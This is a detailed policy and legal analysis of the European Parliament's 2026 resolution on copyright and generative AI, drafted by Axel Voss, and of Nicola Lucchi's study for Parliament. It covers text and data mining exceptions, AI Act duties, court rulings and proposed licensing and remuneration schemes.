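# The European Parliament's Voss report on copyright and generative AI, and the Lucchi study

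## The report, the study and the law they address

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, images, music, video or code from patterns in very large datasets. Copyright protects many of the works in those datasets, and the resolution concerns the terms on which AI developers may copy them. It began as a draft report of 27 June 2025 by Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament. In July 2025 Parliament also published a study on the subject by the law professor Nicola Lucchi. Voss and Lucchi agree that the EU copyright exceptions that developers rely on do not fit the training of generative models, and both want payment for rights holders and more openness from developers. They disagree on the remedy, and Parliament changed much of Voss's draft before the final vote.

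Voss sits with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group. He was rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's report, for the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). Lucchi is a Serra Húnter associate professor of comparative law at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, according to UPF (2025), the university's news service. On Parliament's page for the study, "Serra Hunter" appears beside his name and looks like a second author, but it is part of his academic title.

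*Generative AI and Copyright* describes Lucchi as an external author. One of Parliament's policy departments commissioned the study at JURI's request, but the findings and recommendations are Lucchi's, and Parliament never voted on them. The resolution cites the study in its preamble. Voss and two other members, Daniel Buda and Sabine Verheyen, had proposed such a citation in Parliament's file of amendments of 16 September 2025. Despite citing the study, Parliament backed voluntary licensing rather than the statutory payment scheme that Lucchi considers essential.

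The resolution is not law, so developers don't have to obey it and courts can't apply it as law. In the EU, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law, which Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. Parliament uses an own-initiative report to state a view when it has no bill in front of it. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), a commentary from an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, points out that such a report does not require the Commission to propose legislation or do anything else. The verbs in the resolution are therefore "recommends", "urges" and "calls on". The resolution can still put a majority on record, and Parliament would have to vote on any bill the Commission later proposed.

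### Copyright, exceptions and text and data mining

Copyright arises when an author creates a work and requires no registration. It gives the author exclusive rights, and performers, producers, publishers and broadcasters hold similar "related rights" in their own contributions. The most important right for AI training is the right of reproduction, the right to permit or forbid copying. The EU harmonised it in the 2001 InfoSoc Directive, whose Article 2 covers temporary and permanent copies, in any form, of all or part of a work. A developer that gathers web pages into a training dataset copies them onto its own servers, so it needs either the rights holder's permission or an exception for each protected page.

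An exception is a rule that allows a particular use, such as quotation or parody, without permission. Some exceptions still require payment. For example, where EU countries allow people to copy works for private use, rights holders must receive fair compensation.

The disputed exceptions come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive). They cover text and data mining (TDM), which Article 2(2) defines as any "automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition is broad and does not specify who does the mining or what may happen to the results. The main legal question on which the texts differ is whether it covers the training of a generative model.

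Article 3 of the Directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, to copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable.

Anyone, including companies, can rely on Article 4 for any purpose, subject to two conditions. The user must have lawful access to the work, for instance through a subscription or because it is freely available online, and the rights holder must not have reserved the right to mine it. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), its formal reply to Parliament, explains that the reservation must be express and in an appropriate form, which for material on the open web means machine-readable. Once a rights holder has opted out this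 way, the exclusive right applies again and the developer needs a licence.

A university laboratory that subscribes to a newspaper archive may copy it to study how language changes, even if the newspaper has published a reservation of rights. A software company with the same subscription may copy the archive for a commercial product only if the newspaper has made no reservation. As Parliament reads the law, neither may work from a pirated copy. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that "lawful access" excludes pirated and infringing copies. Voss's *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) had only asked for the concept to be clarified.

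Every exception is subject to the three-step test, which the EU took from international copyright treaties and wrote into Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work (the ways rights holders ordinarily earn money from it), and may not unreasonably prejudice the rights holders' legitimate interests. A use can therefore fall within the wording of an exception and still fail the test, for example if it replaces sales of the original.

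In the draft, Voss invoked the test as a condition on the new legal framework he wanted for generative AI. Parliament used broader wording in the resolution, recalling that any exception to copyright, "including on AI", must satisfy the test. This somewhat helps rights holders because it also covers Article 4. Even if training counts as TDM, they can still argue that copying on this scale fails the test.

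All three texts would leave purely machine-generated output without copyright, on the ground that EU law protects only an author's own intellectual creation. Voss's draft referred to "AI-generated content", which the resolution narrows to content "fully generated by AI" that does not meet the usual criteria. The narrower wording leaves open the possibility of copyright for works that a person makes with the help of AI. UPF reports that Lucchi wants harmonised criteria for protecting such works.

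### The two duties in the AI Act

Copyright law determines which copies are lawful. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can serve many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. Two of the providers' duties concern copyright.

Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting the opt-outs that rights holders have made under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out some practical steps for doing this. The Commission notes that signatories undertake to use web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) that respect robots.txt, a small file in which a website's operator tells crawlers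 which pages to leave alone. Not every provider has signed the Code, as Parliament observes in the resolution, but the duty in the Act also binds those that have not.

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers use it to describe their public and private datasets, list the large publicly available ones, name their crawlers, and give the period of collection and the type of content collected. They also list the top 10% of all domains scraped or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Because the list covers domains rather than individual works, a photographer may learn that a developer scraped a large picture site, but not which pictures it took. A small site may not appear at all. The Commission recommends that providers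 voluntarily answer rights holders' questions about particular domains.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises both duties and received its enforcement powers in August 2026. Voss and Parliament thought the summary gave too little detail, and they proposed the presumption of use largely in response.

### From draft to resolution

Lucchi presented his work at a workshop in Parliament's Brussels building on 4 June 2025. Voss's draft followed on 27 June, with fourteen numbered paragraphs and an explanatory statement in German. Its list of references did not yet include the study, which came out in July. Members then tabled at least 370 amendments, which JURI considered on 13 October.

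The committee approved the amended text on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2026), the tabled version, is dated 25 February 2026 and includes the roll call at the end. All the members of the Socialist, liberal, Green and Left groups who took part voted in favour, as did one member of the conservative ECR group and six of the seven from Voss's own EPP. The remaining EPP member, Henrik Dahl, voted against, as did two members of groups further to the right.

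COMMUNIA notes that nobody tabled further amendments, so the plenary voted on the committee's text, which had grown from fourteen paragraphs in the draft to twenty-nine. It adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, so about three quarters of the members who took part voted in favour. Lacourt (2026) gives the same vote figures in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, written for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

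The tabled report contains two texts. The first is the motion for a resolution, which the committee and the plenary approved. The second is an explanatory statement by Voss, the rapporteur, which members do not vote on. In it, Voss kept proposals that Parliament did not take up, including a provisional flat-rate fee on AI companies' turnover. A quotation from "the Voss report" may therefore come from text that Parliament did not approve.

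An annex lists the organisations that gave Voss input. They include AI and technology companies (Meta, Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Midjourney) and rights holders and their representatives, such as the publisher Axel Springer, Universal Music Group, Getty Images and GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. The list is evidence that both sides had access to the rapporteur, but it does not show whose wording ended up in the text.

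### What the Commission has done since

After the committee vote, Voss said the next step was up to the Commission, according to *JURI Committee Adopts Report on Copyright and Generative AI* (2026), a notice from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The reference on the Commission's formal reply points to 27 July 2026, but the text refers to early June as still to come, so officials probably wrote it in the spring.

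In its reply, the European Commission welcomed the resolution and promised mainly to examine the issues. It was preparing a review of the CDSM Directive, which would include the effect of the TDM exceptions, and it would consider whether copyright law needed adjustment or additional measures. It would also look at ways to ease licensing and help rights holders enforce their rights. A separate study would cover technology for detecting and removing AI output that infringes copyright.

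The most concrete item in the Commission's reply is a nearly finished study of a register of opt-outs. The register would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. A fingerprint could in principle let a developer recognise a reserved photograph wherever someone has reposted it, whereas a robots.txt file protects only the site it is on. Parliament had asked the Commission to assess tools of this kind, with the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) managing the list. The Commission does not say in its reply who would run the register.

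The Commission says little in reply to Parliament's more far-reaching requests. It groups the paragraph on the presumption of use with others on transparency but does not mention a presumption, offering only to explore "complementary mechanisms" for giving rights holders information. It does not respond to the paragraph on models trained outside the EU.

In May 2026, the Commission opened a call for evidence on the 2019 Directive and on a possible "targeted legislative initiative on copyright", as the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) announced. The call ran until 25 June. *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), a report from the regulatory news service MLex, put a possible proposal in early 2027. Parliament had wanted an urgent assessment of the law before the review of the Directive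 began, but the Commission carried out both at the same time.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the resolution. *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a May 2026 commentary on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, says that observers had expected a new initiative for some time. It adds that the Commission did not then expect to reopen the Directive, so any new rules on AI would come in a separate instrument, together with measures on pirated live events, foreign sound recordings and research.

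The same commentary supports legislation but criticises the Commission's call for evidence for treating the use of works by AI as one thing, although training a model and answering a query with it are different acts. When a model is trained on billions of items, there is no workable way to price any one of them. When a chatbot fetches a particular article to answer a question, the link between source and answer is often traceable, so the use can be licensed. Mediation between publishers and AI companies might therefore work for fetched articles but not for training data. This matters because the categories in a call for evidence tend to carry over into the impact assessment and then into the bill.

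On 29 September the Commission opened a second, more detailed consultation, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has one part on licensing and enforcement in generative AI and another on AI imitations of performers. Parliament had raised both subjects in the resolution.

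On the day the consultation closed, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) delivered the first opinion at the EU's Court of Justice on generative AI and copyright. The case, *Like Company v Google*, is a Hungarian dispute over a chatbot's use of news articles. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but analysed them anyway, including under the three-step test. An Advocate General advises the Court and does not bind it. The case matters for the Commission's timetable because the Commission, in its reply to Parliament, had left the interpretation of Article 4 to the judges.

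On 4 November the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promised to "support creators" and to harness AI for the cultural sectors, but the passage did not mention a copyright bill. On 17 November, two days before a meeting of culture ministers, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other member states had urged the Commission to propose new legislation. The Commission had not done so by early December.

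## Whether AI training counts as text and data mining

If training a generative model is text and data mining, the Article 4 exception applies, and a company that meets its conditions owes no payment. If it is not, the company needs a licence for almost every protected work in its dataset. Lucchi argues that there is a "legal mismatch" between training and the exceptions. He relies on six premises, some much stronger than others.

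### What the drafters had in mind

A 2014 study for the European Commission defined text and data mining as the automated processing of digital material to uncover new knowledge, with examples such as research on rare diseases. The Commission's 2016 impact assessment considered similar uses. According to Lucchi, neither document mentions machine learning or neural networks, so nobody can have intended Article 4 as a legal basis for training generative models.

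One of his own footnotes weakens this evidence by tracing Article 4 to Amendment 65 in the Legal Affairs Committee's report on the proposed Directive. The amendment added an optional exception for anyone with lawful access, provided that the rights holder had not reserved the work. Both documents he relies on predate the amendment. They show what the Commission had in mind when it proposed an exception for research organisations, but are little evidence of what Parliament meant by adding a wider one. The final Directive's recital introducing Article 4 also lists developing new applications and technologies among the purposes of mining.

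Axel Voss was the rapporteur for that committee report. In his 2025 draft, he wrote that Article 4 was "neither drafted nor intended" to regulate the practices involved in AI training. He was well placed to know, although a committee adopts its amendments collectively and the footnote does not name the author of this one. Even so, intention may not decide the matter, because EU judges start from the wording of a law, and legislators often choose broad terms to cover techniques not yet invented.

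### Extracting information and absorbing expression

The study's argument centres on the difference between TDM and generative training. TDM finds patterns in existing material, whereas generative training, as Lucchi describes it, absorbs the syntax, style and composition of works so that a model can produce new ones. In his example from medical literature, a researcher might scan a thousand articles for correlations between types of drug and side effects, while a developer might process the same articles so that a system can later write in their style.

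The example does not clearly separate the two purposes it is meant to distinguish. Both people copy the articles in full. From those copies, the developer's software computes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce in a given context. These seem to be "patterns, trends and correlations", which the Directive gives as examples of information. The model produces new text later, when somebody enters a prompt. A user can also ask it which drugs cause which side effects, so a single training run may serve both purposes. Copyright also does not generally protect style, as the study acknowledges.

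The German law professor Tim Dornis, on whose work the study draws heavily, offers better support. He points to Smart Reply, a Google function that suggests answers to emails. It succeeded only after Google added more than 11,000 novels to the training data. Novels contain few facts that would help anyone answer an email, so the improvement presumably came from how the novelists wrote. This is good evidence that training uses expression. But training could still be analysis, because a linguist who mines novels for sentence patterns also studies expression, and Lucchi counts computational linguistics as a lawful analytical use.

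He argues that purpose should decide whether the exception applies. The copying might fall within it if a museum uses a model to reconstruct a damaged painting, but might not if a company uses the same model to sell new pictures in a known artist's style. This test is hard to apply because developers copy works before anyone knows what users will ask for, and a general-purpose model will serve both the museum and the company.

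The third premise is that the EU's Court of Justice reads exceptions to copyright strictly. Lucchi cites *Infopaq*, on short extracts from newspaper articles, and *Pelham*, on a two-second music sample. A strict reading would resolve doubts about the word "analytical" against the developer. But the Court has held that an interpretation must leave an exception effective, and a strict reading cannot ignore words in the definition. Lucchi calls the definition in Article 2(2) "apparently broad and technologically neutral" on page 33 of the study, but on page 41 he writes that the article defines TDM "narrowly", and he ends his quotation before the words "which includes but is not limited to". Voss cut the definition at the same place in the draft.

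Lucchi does not apply this argument to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches outside documents to answer a query. Training changes a model's weights, whereas retrieval leaves them unchanged and may involve only short-lived copies. Citing research by the EUIPO, he accepts that some retrieval systems may fit the TDM exception, or the separate one for temporary copies, better than training does. Companies also license the two uses differently. But he warns that an answer built from a retrieved article can itself infringe copyright, for instance if a summary replaces a visit to the publisher's site.

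### The three-step test

Lucchi also argues that training fails every part of the three-step test. Training is not a special case, because copying on an industrial scale has become normal practice. It conflicts with normal exploitation, because models produce paraphrases, summaries and imitations that meet the demand for the originals, even when they repeat no sentence from them. And it unreasonably prejudices authors, who receive no payment for a use they often don't know about.

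Lucchi's main precedent is a World Trade Organization ruling of 2000 against a US exemption that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without a licence. He infers from it that an exception can fail the test by displacing a licensing market, even if it serves a public interest. The panel also objected that most American bars and restaurants qualified for the exemption, which supports his point about scale. But American songwriters could not withdraw their music from the exemption, whereas Article 4 lets publishers opt out and sell training licences. Whether training passes the test therefore depends largely on whether opt-outs work. Lucchi thinks they do not, because no current protocol can reliably track duplicates of a work across the web.

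The study also cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and other publishers as a sign that companies hesitate to rely on Article 4. The agreements may reflect such hesitation, but developers would probably sign them even if the exception applied, because they would still have to pay for works whose owners had opted out and might want archives that are not on the open web.

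Lucchi becomes more certain as he goes on. He first expresses "serious doubts" about all three parts of the three-step test, then says the test "likely" excludes training, and in the next sentence writes that training "fails each step". *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper on the case now before the Court of Justice, also finds the TDM exception incompatible with the test for generative uses, but concedes that substitution for an original is not a formal criterion of infringement. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argued that the debate had largely neglected the test. Advocate General Szpunar has since concluded that the test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the exception.

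### Memorised works and the ban on formalities

The fifth premise concerns what remains in a model after training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose experiments Lucchi cites, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to repeat paragraphs of its training data word for word, and later extracted individual training images from image generators. If a model can return a text, the text must be in its weights in some form. Under EU law, a copy can count as a reproduction even if no human can read it. The study also repeats the US Copyright Office's inference that anyone who copies such weights might infringe copyright, including companies that had no part in the training.

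This argument is strong for memorised works. Article 4 lets a user keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and it is hard to argue that mining requires a song to stay inside a commercial product for years. But extraction succeeds mainly with material that is duplicated or rare in the training data, so the experiments do not show that a model contains a copy of everything it was trained on. Lucchi goes beyond this evidence when he treats the weights in general as "functionally equivalent to compressed reproductions".

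The last premise comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids states from making the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on a formality. Lucchi argues that Article 4 risks breaching this ban by requiring authors to opt out, often with technical tools that small creators don't know how to use. If he is right, the same problem affects ordinary data mining, so it doesn't show that training is a different activity. Defenders of Article 4 can also reply that the EU could have created an exception with no opt-out, as it did for research in Article 3, and that being able to opt out gives authors more control than that would, though this doesn't resolve the practical difficulty for small creators.

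### How certain the study is, and the case against it

Lucchi's study takes different positions on whether Article 4 covers generative AI training, and is less certain overall than its strongest statements suggest. On page 33, he writes that the claim that commercial training always falls outside Article 4 "may overstate" a position still unsettled in case law and national practice. On page 48, he accepts that the exception may cover some uses if access is lawful and there is no opt-out. Yet on page 44 he writes that Article 4 "cannot be relied upon" to justify copying protected works for generative training, and on page 50 he finds a "clear conclusion" that neither TDM exception covers it.

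COMMUNIA and Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital policy think tank, argue instead that the exception already covers training. They can rely on the wording of Article 2(2) and on the AI Act. The Act's drafters wrote in a recital that developers may use TDM techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse content. The Act also requires developers to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if they needed permission for every work anyway.

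In the draft, Voss called the Act's reference to the Directive "inadequate" and insisted that the Act does not override copyright. Lucchi likewise argues that a transparency law cannot make an infringing copy lawful. Both points are sound, but they don't explain why the legislators wrote the reference as they did. The reference is probably the best evidence that, by 2024, the legislators assumed Article 4 applied to at least part of the training process.

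In replies that the Council of the EU summarised in December 2024, most member states considered the existing legal framework generally sufficient for generative AI. A majority still wanted more clarity, most often about how the TDM exception in Article 4 and its opt-out apply to training, and some thought that certain training uses might fall outside the exception. The replies show little support for new legislation at the time, and no agreement on Article 4.

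The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that treating training as TDM would not make every unlicensed AI product lawful. Article 4 permits copying and extraction but, as Voss noted in the draft, not communicating works to the public, which a chatbot may do when it answers a question.

### From "currently not covered" to "ambiguities"

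The draft contained the same tension as the study. In one recital Voss listed the lawfulness of training as an open question. In another he complained that rights holders could not easily opt out of Article 4 when developers used their works for training, which presupposes that Article 4 applies. But in paragraph 7, where he proposed either a new exception or a wider Article 4, he said that training is "currently not covered". He used the word "ambiguities" only for how the existing exception applies, especially the opt-out standard and the meaning of lawful access.

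In the resolution, Parliament replaced the flat statement with a reference to "ambiguities". The tabled report became the resolution, and in its recitals on training Voss no longer says what the drafters of Article 4 intended. Recital U keeps only his milder point that training is "a specific form of use" whose legal conditions need clarification.

COMMUNIA reads the resolution as recognising that the TDM exceptions apply to AI training. The recitals only partly support this reading. Recital K criticises the opt-out systems as impractical and says that they "may not cover all relevant acts of text and data mining". Recital L lists disregard for TDM opt-outs among the ways in which AI providers break copyright rules. Both passages suggest that Article 4 governs at least some of the copying that AI developers do. However, recital M describes the lawfulness of training on protected works as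 a key legal question, and Parliament's request for an urgent assessment of the law suggests that it had not answered that question. The resolution therefore leaves the point open. A rights holder can cite Voss's draft, but not the resolution Parliament adopted, for the claim that Article 4 excludes training.

### What the courts have decided

The first German case concerned copying before training. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, had compiled a public dataset of links to billions of images with descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its description. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the exception for scientific research. The Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025 and relied on the general TDM exception as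 well. The picture agency's website prohibited automated use, but in ordinary language, which the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Lucchi's study, written before the appeal ruling, cites scholars who stress that assembling a dataset and training a model on it are separate acts. Given that distinction, the Hamburg judgments support applying the exceptions to building a dataset, but they do not prove that the exceptions cover training, because LAION trained no model in the disputed act.

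On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favour of GEMA, the German royalty society, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics both by memorising them in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The law firm Hannes Snellman reports that the court refused to apply the TDM exception because training a model that can reproduce works goes beyond analysis. The court did accept that the exception can cover preparatory copying into a training set. The judgment, which was open to appeal, therefore supports Lucchi's premise about memorisation more than his general conclusion. It is also compatible with the Hamburg rulings, since a copy made for a dataset may be lawful even if the copy left in the model is not.

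Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 4 for the whole EU, and *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is its first opportunity to do so. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals financed by advertising, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and of reproducing them in Gemini's answers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the company relies on the separate EU right of press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool and gave its measurements, although the article did not mention a pool.

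Szpunar treated the two questions on training as hypothetical because he saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles, and because he did not regard training as an "online use", the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). On the substance, he concluded that the TDM exception, as a rule, permits training on protected works. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes how Szpunar applies the exception's two conditions, lawful access and the absence of an opt-out. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection. A robots.txt file is enough to opt out, and a reservation in a website's terms of use may be too, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

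Advocate General Szpunar's analysis is the most serious challenge so far to the study's conclusion. It came after Lucchi wrote in July 2025 that no authoritative legal analysis supported the use of Article 4 for training. Szpunar agrees with Lucchi that training involves acts of reproduction, but thinks the Article 4 exception covers them. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

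Lucchi thought that some retrieval systems might fit the exceptions better than training does, whereas Szpunar finds training generally permissible and sees the greater risk in retrieval. In his view, a chatbot may infringe a publisher's right if it gets past a paywall, or if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Bare facts remain free to use. Lucchi used substitution to argue against training as a whole, while Szpunar applies it to individual answers. Szpunar's version is easier to test because a court can compare the answer with the article.

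Before the opinion, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* urged caution. The society, a group of copyright scholars, feared that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without securing creators' consent or distributing the revenue fairly.

The judges have begun deliberating, and as of early November Cornelißen knew of no date for the judgment. They may reject Szpunar's analysis of Article 4. But if they follow his advice on admissibility, they will not rule on training until another national court refers the question.

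## Consent and payment for training data

The EU can change the terms on which developers train their models, whatever the Court of Justice decides about Article 4. It would have to decide whether rights holders may refuse the use of their work and who sets the price. In the draft report, Voss kept an opt-out and wanted developers to start paying immediately. Lucchi would first require consent and later replace it with a right to payment. Parliament preferred voluntary licences at negotiated prices.

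### Voss's register and turnover fee

Voss would let developers train on a work, under either a new exception or a wider Article 4, unless the rights holder had opted out in a standard, machine-readable form. The EUIPO would run a central register of opt-outs and, where necessary, mediate licences. Rights holders could also record licence offers in the register, so developers might find terms there for using works that had been opted out.

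Paul Keller pointed out in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that this has essentially the same structure as Article 4. A register would make opt-outs easier to find, but authors would still have to opt out.

Voss went further in the German explanatory statement, writing that, for this kind of use, the law could protect only works that carried an opt-out or appeared in the register. The Authors' Rights Initiative, a German body for some 140,000 authors and performers, objected in its *Statement on the Draft JURI Report by MEP Axel Voss* that such a rule risked reversing the principle of automatic copyright and contradicted the Berne Convention. It also noted that performers, among others, often cannot register an opt-out individually. The European Commission describes the register it is studying as a "complementary" way to opt out, which would avoid most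 of this problem.

Voss called on the Commission to immediately require AI providers to pay for training data, although the Commission cannot normally create such a charge without legislation. His explanatory statement suggested a flat fee of perhaps 5 to 7% of worldwide turnover until proper rules were in place.

Keller asked whose revenue the fee would apply to, and from what activity. If a company earned €100 billion in total, of which €10 billion came from AI, it would owe €5 billion to €7 billion if the fee applied to all its revenue, but €500 million to €700 million if it applied only to AI revenue. The fee would also be the same however many European works a model was trained on, although Voss justified it by the value that companies draw from European creators' data.

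The Authors' Rights Initiative supported an immediate duty to pay but called Voss's percentage fee "bold but legally ambiguous", because he had not tied it to an existing right or remedy. The Initiative read the fee as compensation for past infringements, although Voss had presented it as a stopgap and raised retroactive compensation separately. Either kind of fee could affect authors' lawsuits, and the Initiative wanted a guarantee that authors could still sue for damages. It also reported that some rights holders insist on a strict opt-in, while the majority want fair and substantial payment.

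### Lucchi's two stages

Lucchi recommends that the EU abandon the opt-out for generative training and reaffirm a rule of prior consent. In his view, the opt-out treats silence as consent, as if anyone could copy a book unless the author had printed "no copying" on every page.

He argues that an opt-in need not require billions of separate negotiations, because streaming services already obtain blanket licences for large catalogues. He nevertheless calls the opt-in a "necessary transitional measure". In the second stage, a new exception would let developers train without consent, and rights holders would receive a right to payment that they could not waive, for example in a publishing contract. Collective management organisations, which already collect royalties in music and other fields, would distribute the money.

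Lucchi sets this plan beside three lighter models:

| Model | How it works | Existing example or comparison | Main drawback, according to Lucchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary blanket licence | An AI company contracts with a sector's collective management organisation | Radio, some image banks | Covers only willing parties |
| Extended collective licence | National law extends the organisation's licence to non-members, who may opt out | Nordic catch-up television | Needs notices, an opt-out portal and cross-border coordination |
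| Flat levy | The law sets a charge and a fund distributes it | Levies on devices and media for private copying | Does not follow use and may conflict with trade rules |
| Exception with a right to payment | The law permits training and requires payment through collective management organisations | Cable retransmission, artists' resale right | Needs EU legislation and extensive auditing |

Lucchi presents the table as a scale. Policymakers can start with the first two models, without new legislation, and move down the table if gaps remain. But an extended licence depends on national law by definition, and earlier in the study he expects that using one for AI training would require legislative changes. He recommends going straight to the last model anyway, with voluntary pilots alongside it.

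### How the money would be shared

Lucchi accepts that nobody can trace every work in a training set, so he proposes to estimate each group's share. The estimate starts with the group's share of the tokens, the small units into which developers divide training material. A multiplier then raises the share of more valuable categories, such as journalism, professional photographs and scientific publications. The estimate could also be adjusted for later use, such as citations in a model's answers, where data exist.

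Leaving out that last adjustment, the basic calculation is:

payment to a category = total fund × (its token share × its weight) ÷ (the sum of token share × weight for all categories)

The study sets no weights, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the fund holds €100 million. Press articles make up 10% of the tokens and have a weight of 3, books make up 20% with a weight of 2, and other text makes up 70% with a weight of 1. Multiplying each percentage by its weight gives 30, 40 and 70, which add up to 140. The press receives about €21.4 million, books €28.6 million and other text €50 million. Without weights, they would receive €10 million, €20 million and €70 million.

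Raising one category's weight reduces the payments to the others. If the press weight rose from 3 to 5, its payment would grow to about €31.3 million, while books would fall to €25 million and other text to €43.8 million. The choice of weights would therefore be at least as contentious as the size of the fund. Lucchi leaves the weights to consultation with rights holders, collective management organisations and academic experts, overseen by a new unit in the AI Office.

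Lucchi's formula also counts words, image pixels and audio frames alike as tokens, so a 12-megapixel photograph counts as much as 120 novels of 100,000 words each. A workable scheme would need a separate fund for each medium or an agreed conversion rate between them. It would also need token counts for each rights holder, which the AI Act's public summaries do not give.

As a more exact alternative, Lucchi mentions research by Jiachen Wang and colleagues on Shapley values, a method from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much their data improve a model when added to each possible combination of the other contributors' data. The number of combinations doubles with every contributor, so for large datasets the values can only be approximated.

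Lucchi would let small companies pay a simplified lump sum. His example threshold of 500 hours of graphics-processor time a year is very low, since a machine with eight processors would reach it in under three days. Many start-ups that train their own models would exceed it.

### Problems with the plan

The change from consent to payment is easier to defend as a tactic than as a principle. Developers have a reason to accept a payment scheme if they face infringement claims, but not if they can train for free. But Lucchi argues for an opt-in on the grounds that copyright gives authors control, which they cannot recover once a model has learned from their work. His exception would end this control permanently. An illustrator who wanted nothing to do with image generators could refuse in the first stage, but could only receive payment in the second.

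Lucchi is also inconsistent about which stage is final. On page 122 he says the opt-in is not "a permanent end-state", but on page 126 he refers to "the ultimate move to an opt-in scheme". If the Court finds that training already falls outside Article 4, the first stage needs little more than an official clarification. If it follows Advocate General Szpunar, who thinks that Article 4 generally covers training, the EU would have to pass one law to require consent and another to remove the requirement, so it would make more sense to legislate for payment straight away.

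It is also doubtful that payment would satisfy the three-step test. Lucchi thinks free training fails all three steps, and payment mainly helps with the third, which forbids unreasonable prejudice to rights holders. Payment does not make industrial copying a special case or stop a model's output from competing with the originals. On page 43 he cites the World Trade Organization ruling on American bars and shops to support the point that an exception with "some form of compensation" may still fail. Yet on page 134 he rates his own paid exception as highly compatible with the test.

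The ruling is weaker support for this point than he suggests, because the American exemption was free and the panel did not have to judge a paid one. His precedents for a paid exception are not very close. EU law on cable retransmission lets collecting societies refuse permission. The artist's resale right gives artists a share of the price when a dealer resells their work, but it does not remove any power to forbid copying. The closest precedent is the private copying levy, which compensates for an exception, but Lucchi calls such levies "often misaligned with AI training logic".

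His model clause also has a drafting problem. Paragraph 1 permits training if the developer pays. Under paragraph 7, works with a machine-readable opt-out "shall not fall under the obligation in paragraph 1". The only obligation in paragraph 1 is to pay, so read literally, the clause lets developers train on opted-out works without paying the author.

Lucchi probably meant that opted-out works fall outside the exception, so that developers need a licence for them. But that would bring back the opt-out he rejects and add payment for rightsholders who don't opt out. Paragraph 7 also returns a work to paragraph 1 if somebody has removed or ignored its opt-out "without justification", so a developer who ignores an opt-out apparently owes only the ordinary payment. To protect refusals, the clause would have to exclude opted-out works from the permission and make their use subject to ordinary infringement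 remedies.

### Parliament's preference for voluntary licences

In its resolution, the European Parliament (2026) instead wants the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators and small companies, with support from the EUIPO. Rights holders must remain free to decide whether to license their works and at what price. This rules out Lucchi's second stage, which would take both decisions away from them.

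Parliament also did not adopt his first stage, a general opt-in for training. It asks the Commission to assess tools for opting works out through a few standard formats, and it wants earlier refusals to remain valid. If Article 4 covers training, the market for licences depends on rightsholders opting out. A photographer whose pictures are freely available online with no opt-out has little to sell, because developers can already copy them for free.

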